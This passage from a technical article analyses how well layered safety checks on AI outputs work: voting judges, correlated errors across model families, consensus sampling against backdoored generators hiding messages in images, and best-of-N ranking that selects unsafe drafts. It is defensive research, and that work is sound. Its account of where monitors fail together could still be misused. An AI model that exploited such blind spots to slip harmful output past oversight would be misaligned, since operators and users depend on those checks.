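The secret-key result also makes the average-based estimator look more accurate than it is. The pipeline rejected 137 drafts, only one of them wrongly, and released 32 unsafe ones, so 168 of the 1,137 drafts (15%) were unsafe, well below the 22% in the sample of 50. Of those 168, 19% passed the vote, more than twice the 8% that the formula predicts. The sample's overestimate of the unsafe share partly canceled the formula's underestimate of the share that would pass. The draft-by-draft estimator implies that about 16% would pass, which is compatible with the result. Watts and Sokol recommend this estimator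 whenever there is enough data.

They chose the six-check rule because it would produce enough failures to count, although better rules exist. For the secret key, the tested rule takes about 12 times as much compute as an unchecked draft, according to the average-based formula. Three unanimous checks would take 7.7 times as much compute as an unchecked draft and, by the same formula, lower the failure rate to 0.2%.

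### One failure in a trillion

Watts and Sokol also extrapolate much further, to one failure in a trillion. With the best choices of n and k, the average-based estimator puts the cost of reaching that rate at 50 times the cost of an unchecked draft for the algebra task and 41 times for the secret key. The draft-by-draft estimator gives 109 and 160 times. In all four cases, the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly linearly as the cost rises. By the draft-by-draft estimator, each tenfold reduction in the failure rate adds about 10 times the cost of an unchecked draft for the algebra task and 13 times for the secret key.

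They prove that this pattern continues indefinitely if the response with the highest approval rate is safe. As n grows, the share of approvals a draft receives approaches its true approval rate. A threshold just below the highest rate then lets the safe response pass and makes responses with lower rates exponentially unlikely to pass. The condition held in both samples, but these contained only 62 and 11 unsafe drafts.

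Suppose instead that a share φ of unsafe drafts passes every check, perhaps because they contain a kind of harm that the judge does not recognize. These drafts survive any number of votes, so

F ≥ bφ / (bφ + 1 − b)

For b = 5% and φ = 1%, the floor is about 0.05%. The next table shows how quickly voting reaches this floor. A single check still misses 5% of unsafe drafts on average, but now one percentage point of that comes from drafts that every check misses.

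| Approvals required | Ordinary prompt, φ = 0 | Ordinary prompt, φ = 1% | Hard prompt, φ = 0 | Hard prompt, φ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.29% | 0.29% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.016% | 0.075% | 2.7% | 11% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.006% | 0.056% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0002% | 0.057% | 0.03% | 8.9% |
| Floor | 0% | 0.053% | 0% | 8.3% |

With φ at 1%, the four-of-five rule fails about 300 times as often as the binomial formula predicts. It does slightly worse than the three-of-five rule because it rejects more safe drafts while still passing the undetectable unsafe ones. No voting rule can separate an unsafe draft from a typical safe one if the checks approve both equally often, even if the unsafe draft doesn't pass every check.

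A sample of 50 or 100 drafts can't rule out such a group. If 1% of unsafe drafts belonged to it, a sample with 11 unsafe drafts would have a 10% chance of including one, and a sample with 62 would have a 46% chance. If none appeared, φ could still be as high as 24% given the smaller sample or 4.7% given the larger, at 95% confidence. For a failure rate of one in a trillion on the secret-key task, φ would have to be below about 3.5 in a trillion. Confirming that would take about 850 billion unsafe drafts, none of which passed every check.

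The trillion figure therefore comes from extending a fitted curve into a region where nobody has data. Watts and Sokol write that the condition in their proof is impossible to guarantee fully when there are so many possible responses, and they recommend separate experiments before any high-stakes use. Their evidence is good for moderate improvements, such as from 22% to 3%.

### Repeating one judge

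φ depends partly on where the checks come from. Rerunning a classifier that always gives the same text the same score adds nothing, but rerunning a language model that samples its verdicts helps, because repetition reduces the random part of the error. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority verdict from three runs of the same model matched human judgments better than an average single run did, and for two of the models it also beat the best single run.

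Repeating a check on the same draft does not remove the judge's systematic errors. A judge that overrates long-winded answers, for example, will do so on every call, as *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes earlier work by Tan and colleagues on "self-consistent errors", in which a model repeatedly returns the same wrong answer. Methods that look for errors by checking whether a model contradicts itself did worse than chance on these.

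Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that errors in repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 across six different models of similar accuracy. These were answers to exam questions rather than safety verdicts, but the same pattern seems likely for judges because a verdict is also an answer to a question.

### Judges from different families

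A family is the set of models from one developer or model line. Judges from different families share fewer errors than judges from the same family, but their errors are still far from independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their majority counted as the truth. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of votes with a formula from survey statistics:

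n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the average correlation. Nine judges are worth 2.2 independent ones by this measure. As n grows, n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, so at this correlation no panel is worth more than about 2.6 votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. They all agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and sampling at a higher temperature hardly changed the effective number of judges, and having the judges reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Weighting the judges by accuracy didn't help much either.

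Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are debatable. These items explain only part of the result, because the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Other studies give similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online products. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured 15 open models' judgments of whether claims were true, using both the models' answers and probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations). The table uses the probe figures from that study and Chen's figures for 15 models that answered general questions.

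| | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.6 of 21 |
| Chen | 0.53 | 0.46 | 2.0 of 15 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 | pairs only |

Coming from different developers is only weak evidence that two models are independent. Each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar across developers as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time in one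 large dataset and 60% in another, and that accurate models agreed on errors more often. On the benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

A panel can outperform every individual judge, as the one in *SynthAVE* did. But most of the achievable independence comes from the first few judges (five of Kohli's nine already gave 90% of it), so a large panel is hard to justify.

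Some shared errors may come from the instructions rather than the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 confident errors by another type of automated judge and showed the same cases to three language models. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 were expected. The written criterion may actually support the answer marked wrong, with the human label departing from it. A safety team whose judges all disagree with its reviewers in the same way should therefore reread its policy before adding another judge.

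### What two judges miss together

The correlation has a direct effect on the share of unsafe drafts that two judges both accept. Gorbett and colleagues write it as

β₁β₂ + ρ · √[β₁(1 − β₁) · β₂(1 − β₂)]

The product β₁β₂ is the rate at which independent judges would both miss, and the rest is the extra overlap from correlation. Two independent judges that each miss 5% would both miss 0.25%. With a correlation of 0.36, they both miss 2.0%, about eight times as many. If false rejections are independent, requiring both judges to approve lowers F on the hard prompt from 33% to about 18%, compared with 2.7% if misses were independent too.

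Gorbett and colleagues found almost no benefit from mixing families in their own data. Pairs of probes from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims on average, and pairs from different families 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, and the probes' accuracy mattered more than whether their families differed. But these probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, so they would often have failed together by chance alone. With judges that each miss 5%, nearly all the joint misses come from the correlation between their errors. Lowering that correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint misses by a quarter, from 2.0% to 1.5%. Diversity is therefore probably worth more to a good safety layer than the averages suggest, provided that it does not mean adding a worse judge.

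Pairwise figures are still not enough to calculate how often every judge misses the same unsafe draft. Suppose three judges each miss 5% of unsafe drafts, and every pair jointly misses 1.5%. The share that all three miss could be anything from zero to 1.5%, depending on how many of the drafts missed by one pair are also missed by the third judge. Chen proves that for any group of three or more models, individual error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine the rate at which all of them fail together.

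Chen models the worst case in the same way as the floor described above. The models all fail together on some fraction of questions and fail independently on the rest, so adding models reduces the joint failure rate only to that fraction. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers, all 67 failed on 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Its predictions matched the observed rate for pairs, but the gap grew with the number of models.

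The format of the task made a large difference. At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, but when Chen removed the options from 79 questions in the same benchmark, every model failed the same 10. A safety verdict has only two options, so judges may all be wrong together less often than models that have to write an answer. Kohli still found 51 unanimous errors on a task with three options, so a short list of options does not rule them out.

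An operator should therefore measure joint misses directly, by running all the judges on the same labeled unsafe drafts and counting those that the whole panel accepts. If the panel accepts none of 300 such drafts, φ could still be as high as 1%. Labeling a random sample of the drafts that the panel has released can reveal kinds of harm missing from that test set.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no labels. Each judge is given two opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two judges both accept both claims, they must share an error. For a safety judge, the claims could be that a draft does and does not reveal a certain secret. Counting these cases gives only a lower limit on shared errors, because the check misses cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one. In three of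 the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and the check could certify only 2% to 11%.

The same study also trained a detector to find errors that two probes share. A more accurate probe, trained only to recognize true claims, was better at finding them. An operator with money for one more check should probably first see whether the same money would buy a better judge.

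### Consensus sampling

Some harms are undetectable from the output, whichever judge checks it. A model could hide a message in an innocent-looking picture or plant a flaw in a long program. Kalai and colleagues designed consensus sampling for such cases. It uses several generators instead of several judges, and assumes that the safe models among them would almost never write an unsafe answer.

In a small example, three models can each give one of three answers, one of which, X, is unsafe. Two of the models are safe and the third is compromised, but the algorithm is given only a lower bound on the number of safe models, s = 2.

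| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model 1 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| Safe model 2 | 40% | 59.9% | 0.1% |
| Compromised model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average of the two lowest | 20% | 19.95% | 0.1% |
| Average of all three | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.4% |
| Chance of acceptance | 60% | 60% | 0.3% |

The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two averages in the table. If it accepts no answer in R rounds, it abstains.

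The chance of drawing an answer and then accepting it is the average of the two lowest probabilities the models give it. One round releases A or B about 40% of the time, X 0.1% of the time, and nothing the remaining 60%. With five rounds, the algorithm abstains on 7.7% of requests and releases X for 0.23%, below the guaranteed limit of 5 × 0.1%, or 0.5%. A model picked at random would give X a third of the time.

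The chance of abstaining is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the sum of the "two lowest" row (about 40% in the example). Z depends on the safe models' overlap, which is how much probability they assign to the same answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that if more than half the models are safe, Z is at least this overlap divided by s. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 20%, the algorithm abstains on at most 35% of requests after ten rounds.

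Low overlap between the models is the practical obstacle. Even if two models agree on 99% of the probability for each word, their overlap on a 300-word answer could be as low as 5%, and the method could then abstain 78% of the time after ten rounds. It works much better for short answers with few options. Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to create overlap, such as having the large models write only short hints that a small, trusted model uses to write the answer.

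The assumption about safe models matters even more. If a second model in the example also always gave X, the algorithm would never accept A or B, and every answer it released would be X. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. An attacker would have to plant a backdoor in several models at once, while a single jailbreak often works on many models.

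The experiment with real outputs was small. It used two ordinary image sources and a third that hid a 20-digit number in its pictures. The algorithm never released a picture with a hidden number over 30 prompts, and abstentions fell from 37% with one round to none with four. With 30 trials, the true rate of unsafe releases could still be as high as 12%. The attack was also easy to catch, because the compromised source gave its own pictures a probability of 100%.

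### A variant that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful and proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always answers. The first R rounds are the same, except that the algorithm records the rejected answers. If all R rounds fail, it takes the s rejected answers that had the highest chance of acceptance. It then releases the one with the largest total probability under the n − s models that give it the highest probability, where n is the number of models.

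This gives up the guarantee in exactly the cases where the original would abstain. The limit on unsafe answers becomes

R × (average unsafe rate of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ(U)

where ρ(U) is the chance that the last step releases an unsafe answer. Nothing limits ρ(U) except that it is a probability. The paper treats the added term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows, but with little overlap it shrinks very slowly. If Z is 2%, it is still 82% after ten rounds.

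In the example with three models, the last step can also favor the wrong answer. X has the highest probability under any single model, so the algorithm releases X whenever it is one of the two finalists. That happens in at least a quarter of the cases that reach this step. With five rounds, the total share of unsafe answers rises from 0.23% to about 2.3%, above the original limit of 0.5%.

For a pipeline with a harmless fallback, the original, which can abstain, is clearly safer than the variant. In the paper's experiments, simulated attackers controlled some of the models, and an answer counted as safe if it came from a safe model. With unsafe models in the minority, the original released answers from unsafe models for about 8% of requests, and the variant did so for 17%. The variant had the higher "safe rate", 83% against 20%, because that score treats an abstention as a failure, and the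 original abstained on 72% of requests while the variant never did. When the unsafe models coordinated their attack, the original released their answers for 16% of requests and the variant for 32%.

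## Choosing the highest-scoring accepted draft

When several drafts for the same request pass the judge, an operator will often want to send the best one. A filter-then-rank pipeline draws all N drafts at once and releases the accepted draft that scores highest on a reward model, a second model that estimates how good an answer is. The released failure rate F does not depend on N when the pipeline releases the first accepted draft, but with ranking it can fall steeply as N grows if the reward model gives its highest scores to safe drafts, or rise steeply if it gives them to unsafe ones.

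### LaMDA

Google's LaMDA, an early example, used one model both to write candidate answers and to score them for safety and quality. The safety score was trained on crowdworkers' labels for responses from 8,000 conversations. In some of these conversations, people had deliberately tried to provoke the model. A response counted as safe if at least two of three crowdworkers found no violation of any safety objective.

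*LaMDA* reports that on 1,458 turns of provocative conversation, its largest model gave safe responses 88% of the time before this training and 94.6% afterwards, so unsafe responses fell by more than half. The earlier version also ranked 16 candidates at a time, but by probability and length, with no safety filter. The filter probably accounts for only part of the improvement. At the same stage, Google used the safety and quality scores to select 800,000 of 2.5 million dialogue turns and retrained the generator on them, which would have made its drafts safer before any filtering.

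### Ranking in the worked example

On the hard prompt, 9% of drafts are safe and accepted, and 4.5% are unsafe and accepted. If the reward scores have nothing to do with safety, a third of the released answers are unsafe at any N. Suppose instead that every accepted unsafe draft outscores every accepted safe one. The pipeline then releases an unsafe answer whenever the batch contains an accepted unsafe draft, so

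F = [1 − (1 − bβ)^N] / [1 − (1 − A)^N]

In the opposite case, safe drafts always score higher than unsafe ones, so the pipeline releases an unsafe answer only if no safe draft passed. The numerator becomes (1 − (1 − b)(1 − α))^N − (1 − A)^N.

| Drafts in the batch, N | F, hard prompt, safe drafts score higher | F, hard prompt, unsafe drafts score higher | F, ordinary prompt, unsafe drafts score higher |
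|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 0.29% |
| 3 | 30% | 37% | 0.75% |
| 10 | 20% | 48% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 90% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.008% | 99% | 22% |

With the same judge and a good ranking, a large batch nearly eliminates unsafe releases, even on the hard prompt. If the ranking is bad, a large batch makes unsafe releases nearly certain on that prompt. A bad ranking also makes batches riskier on the ordinary prompt, where a batch of ten can raise the failure rate more than eightfold, while redrawing after a rejection adds almost no risk.

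Real reward models fall between these extremes. A reward model that measures helpfulness will tend to give a high score to an answer that does what the user asked. If the user asked for something harmful, the highest-scoring draft that the judge accepts may well be unsafe.

### When an unsafe release becomes near certain

Wachi and colleagues call the release of an unsafe draft that passed the filter "safety hacking", and they prove limits on how often it happens. For any score t, let S(t) be the chance that a single draft is safe, passes the judge and scores above t, and let U(t) be the same chance for an unsafe draft. The probability of an unsafe release is then at least

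(1 − S(t))^N − (1 − S(t) − U(t))^N

This is the chance that no accepted safe draft scores above t and at least one accepted unsafe draft does, in which case an unsafe draft is selected. This lower bound holds for every t, so the best bound uses the t that makes it largest. A similar argument gives an upper bound.

In the simplest case, some unsafe drafts outscore every safe draft that the generator could write. Suppose that 1% of all drafts are unsafe, pass the judge and score that high. If t is the highest score a safe draft can get, S(t) is zero and the bound becomes

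1 − (1 − 0.01)^N

If the judge wrongly gives a high score to 1% of drafts, the chance that a batch contains at least one of them is 10% for ten drafts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. Keeping that chance below 1% with 100 drafts would require a share of about one in 10,000. A more accurate judge lowers the share, but unless it falls to zero, a large enough batch will almost certainly contain one of these drafts.

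As N grows, the probability of releasing an unsafe draft approaches 100% if the scores of accepted unsafe drafts have a heavier upper tail than those of accepted safe drafts, meaning that very high scores become rare more slowly among the unsafe drafts. The unsafe drafts don't have to outscore every possible safe draft. Formally, Wachi and colleagues require a score level, which can rise with N, above which the expected number of accepted safe drafts shrinks to zero while the expected number of accepted unsafe drafts grows without limit. If this condition holds only for some prompts, the failure rate over all traffic eventually reaches at least those prompts' share.

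In a simulation from the same paper, 39% of drafts are safe and accepted, 1% are unsafe and accepted, and the judge correctly rejects the rest. Safe drafts have a true quality of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on safe drafts and 1.0 on unsafe ones. Unsafe answers make up 2.3% of releases with one draft and 99.96% with 8,192. A batch of 8,192 contains about 3,200 accepted safe drafts, with a top score typically around 1.5, and only about 80 accepted unsafe drafts, with a top score typically around 2.6. When the errors have the same standard deviation for both kinds of draft, the unsafe share falls to zero by 32 drafts.

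So the average accuracy of the judge and the reward model is a poor measure of the risk. Both models can be wrong on only a tiny share of drafts, and ranking a large batch will still select one of those drafts if they have the highest scores.

### The experiment with language models

Wachi and colleagues also tested this on 714 harmful or adversarial prompts from three public collections, with 256 drafts per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and it accepted drafts with a safety score of at least 0.95. They ranked the accepted drafts with one reward model, Beaver, then again with another, Skywork. Both runs used the same drafts and judge decisions, so any difference in results comes from the ranking.

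The system releases an unsafe draft either when no safe draft passed or when an unsafe draft outscored the safe drafts that passed. The table gives each as a share of the cases in which at least one draft passed.

| | Unsafe releases | No safe draft available | Unsafe draft outscored safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1, either reward model | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| N = 256, Beaver | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
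| N = 256, Skywork | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

With 256 drafts, a safe one was nearly always available, so a perfect ranking would have cut unsafe releases to 1.6%. Both reward models did much worse. Choosing drafts with Beaver was worse than releasing a single accepted draft, and choosing with Skywork was somewhat better. Beaver is the helpfulness model from a project that trained separate models for helpfulness and harm, which probably explains why it scored unsafe drafts so highly. As N grew, Beaver's scores for the released answers kept improving, while ratings from another language model, which took safety into account, got worse.

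The researchers repeated the Beaver test with ShieldGemma, a Google safety classifier, as the judge. Among answered requests, unsafe releases rose from 12.1% with one draft to 14.8% with 256 (standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points), so this increase alone is modest evidence. The increase looks larger as a share of all requests, from roughly 10.4% to 14.6%, because the pipeline used the fallback for 14% of requests with one draft and 1.3% with 256. At N = 256, both safe and unsafe drafts passed in about 39% of answered cases, and an unsafe draft scored highest in 35% of those. On the same drafts, a ranking that always favored unsafe drafts would have produced about 40% unsafe releases, and one that always favored safe drafts about 1%.

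All these figures treat the labels of a third classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, as correct. Its errors could matter more here than in an ordinary test because ranking does not select drafts at random. For example, if the HarmBench classifier wrongly flags detailed, confident answers and Beaver scores such answers highly, part of the increase would come from labeling errors. Checking this would require people to label a sample of the top-ranked drafts. The fall with Skywork was also measured only in batches of up to 256, so unsafe drafts could still have a heavier tail of high scores that would show up in larger batches.

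An operator can run the same test before turning on ranking, using a set of hard prompts whose accepted drafts have been labeled by humans. Across the prompts with both safe and unsafe accepted drafts, the operator compares how often an unsafe draft ranks first with the average unsafe share of accepted drafts per prompt. If unsafe drafts rank first more often than that, ranking makes the pipeline less safe than choosing an accepted draft at random.

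### Limiting how much the ranking can favor one draft

Ranking also causes problems when quality is the only concern. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that choosing the top-scoring draft reduces true quality once the number of drafts passes a critical point, because the highest scores include the reward model's largest errors. They propose choosing a draft at random, with a probability that rises only in proportion to its score, and prove that quality then does not decline as the number of drafts grows.

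Wachi and colleagues apply the same idea to the drafts that the judge has accepted. Their sampler first limits the reward scores to a fixed range of width R, so that no single score can be enormous. It then gives a draft with score r the weight

w = max(0, (r − λ)/β′)

where β′ sets how cautious the sampler is (the paper calls it β, which is the miss rate here) and λ is whatever number makes the weights average one. A draft's chance of release is its weight divided by the number of accepted drafts. If four accepted drafts score 1, 2, 3 and 4 and β′ is 1, their chances are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. With β′ = 4 they are 16%, 22%, 28% and 34%, much closer to an equal chance for each. With β′ at 0.25 or less, the top draft always wins, as in plain ranking.

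No weight can exceed 1 + R/β′, so the sampler can multiply the share of unsafe drafts by at most that factor, however large the batch. With R/β′ = 4, the released failure rate is at most five times F, or 1.5% on the ordinary prompt. The paper states its guarantee differently, as a limit on the distance from F:

√[(R/β′) · F · (1 − F)]

For the same settings, this limit allows about 11% unsafe releases, so the simpler limit is more useful when F is small. On the hard prompt, where F is a third, neither limit rules anything out.

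A simple alternative is to rank only the first m accepted drafts. The chance that at least one of them is unsafe is 1 − (1 − F)^m, which is less than m times F, and the chance that the chosen draft is unsafe can't exceed this under any ranking. With m = 5, the limit on the ordinary prompt is again just under 1.5%. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives some support for small batches. It shows that plain ranking is optimal for win rate, meaning how often the chosen answer beats a comparison answer, if N is well chosen. Its regularized method behaves like plain ranking up to a certain batch size and does not get worse as N grows further.

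All these methods choose among drafts the judge accepted, with no information about which are unsafe. If the sampler gave every accepted draft the same weight, the failure rate would be exactly F. Only a better judge, a better generator or a ranking that happens to favor safe drafts can bring the failure rate below that. In the simulation, the sampler with β′ = 1 kept unsafe releases between 1.5% and 2.4% at every batch size. With β′ = 0.02, which is close to plain ranking, unsafe releases reached 15% at N = 8,192.

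The cautious sampler can also be less safe than plain ranking. In the experiment with Skywork at N = 256, it released unsafe answers in 8.7% of cases, compared with 6.8% for plain ranking. Skywork gave its highest scores mostly to safe drafts, and the sampler lost part of that advantage by sometimes releasing lower-scoring ones. An operator therefore has to know whether the reward model tends to score safe or unsafe drafts higher before choosing between the two methods.

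In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) try to choose automatically between plain ranking and a more cautious sampler for each prompt. For scores with a fixed maximum, their analysis favors caution when many drafts score close to the maximum and plain ranking when few do. Their method uses the highest scores in the batch to estimate which case applies, then adjusts the weights accordingly. On mathematics, multiple-choice and general instruction tasks with up to 1,024 drafts, it avoided both the decline of plain ranking and the early plateau of the cautious sampler.

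I don't expect this to solve the safety problem, because the estimate pools all the scores, so we can't use it to tell whether the top group of drafts is safe or unsafe.

The estimate is also noisy with fewer than about 50 drafts, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge, and few services would draw that many for one request.

### Putting harm into the score

Another option is to include safety in the ranking itself. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, do without a hard filter and rank drafts by

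reward − λ × harm

where a second learned model supplies the harm score and λ is the price of harm. The operator chooses a limit on the average harm score and finds the λ that meets it on a small set of calibration prompts. This is easy to compute because the average harm never rises as λ increases, so a simple search that keeps halving the range finds the right value. The calculation is exact for a sampler that favors high scores smoothly, and ranking a batch approximates that sampler.

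The limit applies to average harm across answers, so a harmful draft can still win if its reward is high enough. If the combined score is reward minus λ times harm, and λ = 2, a draft with a reward of 8 and a harm score of 2 (combined score 4) beats one with a reward of 3 and a harm score of 0.1 (combined score 2.8). That is a poor rule for instructions that could get someone killed, however helpful they are otherwise. An operator could keep the filter and use the combined score only to rank the drafts that pass, which should help when the reward model tends to score unsafe drafts higher. But the harm model also makes errors, and ranking will favor unsafe drafts whose harm it underestimates.

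### Thresholds that rise with the number of drafts

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers in which people picked the better one. Its scores can therefore rank drafts, but they have no zero point that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, so the top-scoring draft of 32 may still be unacceptable. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) adds a third choice to the training data, rejecting both answers. A score above zero then means that people would be more likely to choose the answer than to reject everything on offer. The same model can then act as both judge and ranker, and the pipeline releases the top-scoring draft if its score is high enough.

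A fixed threshold of zero becomes less reliable as N grows. On a hard prompt, nearly every additional draft is bad, and each one is another chance for the model to overrate a bad draft. Rho and Lee correct for this by raising the threshold. Let G(r) be the share of drafts for hard prompts that score r or less. The chance that all N drafts score r or less is G(r)^N, since the drafts are independent. With a single draft and a threshold of zero, the pipeline correctly releases nothing with probability G(0). To keep that probability the same for N drafts, the threshold τ must satisfy

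G(τ)^N = G(0)

and therefore

τ = G⁻¹(G(0)^(1/N))

where G⁻¹ converts a share back into a score. If the result is negative, the threshold is zero.

For example, suppose 0.5% of drafts for hard prompts score above zero. With 32 drafts and no adjustment, the chance that at least one scores above zero is 15%. The adjusted threshold is the score that only about one draft in 6,400 exceeds, which brings the chance back to 0.5%. This adjustment is the Šidák correction, which statisticians use when they run many tests at once.

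This rule is compatible with the stopping rule for redrawing, whose threshold loosens as the pipeline approaches its cap. The stopping rule assumes that each draft's estimated risk is accurate, while the rising threshold here protects against estimates that are too favorable. For the judge in the worked example, keeping the chance that any of ten unsafe drafts passes at 5% requires cutting the miss rate to 0.51% per draft. On the bell-curve model, that would raise the false rejection rate from 10% to about 36%.

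### The Rho and Lee experiment

Rho and Lee tested the method on a very small model, Gemma 3 270M, which continued the openings of movie reviews. A continuation was acceptable if a separate classifier rated its sentiment positive. They simulated the preference data by adding random noise to the same classifier's scores. The test involved no harmful content, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how large the benefit would be in a safety layer.

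With a fixed threshold of zero, the number of wrong acceptances rose from 104 with one draft to 210 with 32. The alternative drew 16 drafts and released the best if it scored above 0.599. Otherwise it drew 16 more and released the best of all 32 if it scored above 0.748. This cut wrong acceptances to 63. The paper gives the number of test prompts as 1,000, but its detailed counts add up to 2,000, so the rates per prompt are uncertain. The detailed counts for a budget of 32 drafts are:

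| | Wrong acceptances | Correct acceptances | Wrong rejections | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold zero | 210 | 1,539 | 74 | 177 |
| Two batches of 16, threshold zero | 225 | 1,510 | 73 | 192 |
| Two batches of 16, rising threshold | 63 | 1,053 | 548 | 336 |

The middle row shows that early stopping alone did not reduce wrong acceptances, so the improvement must come from the higher threshold. The share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from 12% to 5.6%, but wrong rejections rose more than sevenfold, and 44% of cases ended without an accepted answer. That would be far too many for a chatbot that refuses whenever no answer is accepted.

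Early stopping also weakens the guarantee slightly, because the pipeline checks the scores more than once. With two equal batches, the chance that the pipeline correctly releases nothing on a hard prompt is G(0)^1.5 instead of G(0), so a wrong acceptance is about 1.5 times as likely as intended. With eight batches of four, the factor is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8, or about 2.7. An operator can compensate by starting with a threshold stricter than zero.

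Estimating the threshold is harder, because it depends on the rarest scores. Rho and Lee drew 150 drafts for each of 500 prompts and counted a prompt as hard if a statistical test showed that fewer than 5% of its drafts would score above zero. In practice, at most one of a hard prompt's 150 drafts scored above zero. Even if all 500 prompts had been hard, only about 16 of the 75,000 scores could have been above the threshold for 32 drafts. A service ranking larger batches would need many more drafts from hard prompts to set its threshold reliably.

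## Cost, delay and what happens when every draft is rejected

Rejected drafts cost money and take time even though no user sees them. Both depend mainly on the acceptance probability A, so a pipeline can be far slower and more expensive on hard prompts than on ordinary ones.

### The cost of a released answer

Let g be the cost of writing one draft and j the cost of judging it. Without a cap, the pipeline draws 1/A drafts on average, so the expected cost of a released answer is

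(g + j) / A

A cap of N drafts does not change this figure, because it reduces the number of drafts and the number of accepted answers in the same proportion. It does limit spending on any one request, but the operator must also pay for the fallback on the share of requests that end without an accepted draft, which is (1 − A)^N.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 2,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer costs 3.6 cents, or about 4 cents if judging adds a tenth to the cost. With the judge from the worked example, a released answer would cost 4.6 cents on the ordinary prompt and 29 cents on the hard one. If 1% of requests are hard and there is no cap on drafts, those requests use 6% of all drafts.

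### The slowest requests

The average is a poor guide to the longest waits. In a pipeline without a cap, a request needs more than k drafts with probability (1 − A)^k, which gives the following figures.

| | Ordinary prompt | Hard prompt | Traffic with 1% hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of drafts | 1.17 | 7.4 | 1.23 |
| 95% of requests finish within | 2 | 21 | 2 |
| 99% finish within | 3 | 32 | 3 |
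| 99.9% finish within | 4 | 48 | 16 |

If a draft takes eight seconds to write and one second to judge, four drafts take 36 seconds and 48 take more than seven minutes. In the mixed traffic, three drafts are enough for 99% of requests, but 99.9% takes 16, because nearly all the requests that still have no accepted draft after the fourth are hard. A cap of three drafts limits the wait to 27 seconds, and an operator might choose that cap for safety reasons anyway.

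### Drafting in parallel

The pipeline can also write several drafts at once. The table compares three ways of generating up to three drafts for an ordinary prompt, using the same timings. All three leave 0.29% of requests without an answer.

| | Average drafts | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1.16 | 10.5 s | 27 s |
| One, then two together | 1.29 | 10.3 s | 18 s |
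| Three together | 3 | 9 s | 9 s |

Generating three drafts at once uses 2.6 times as many drafts as generating them one at a time until one is accepted, and saves the average user a second and a half. Starting with one draft and adding two only if it is rejected seems a better tradeoff. Compared with going one at a time, it cuts the longest wait by a third and uses about 10% more drafts.

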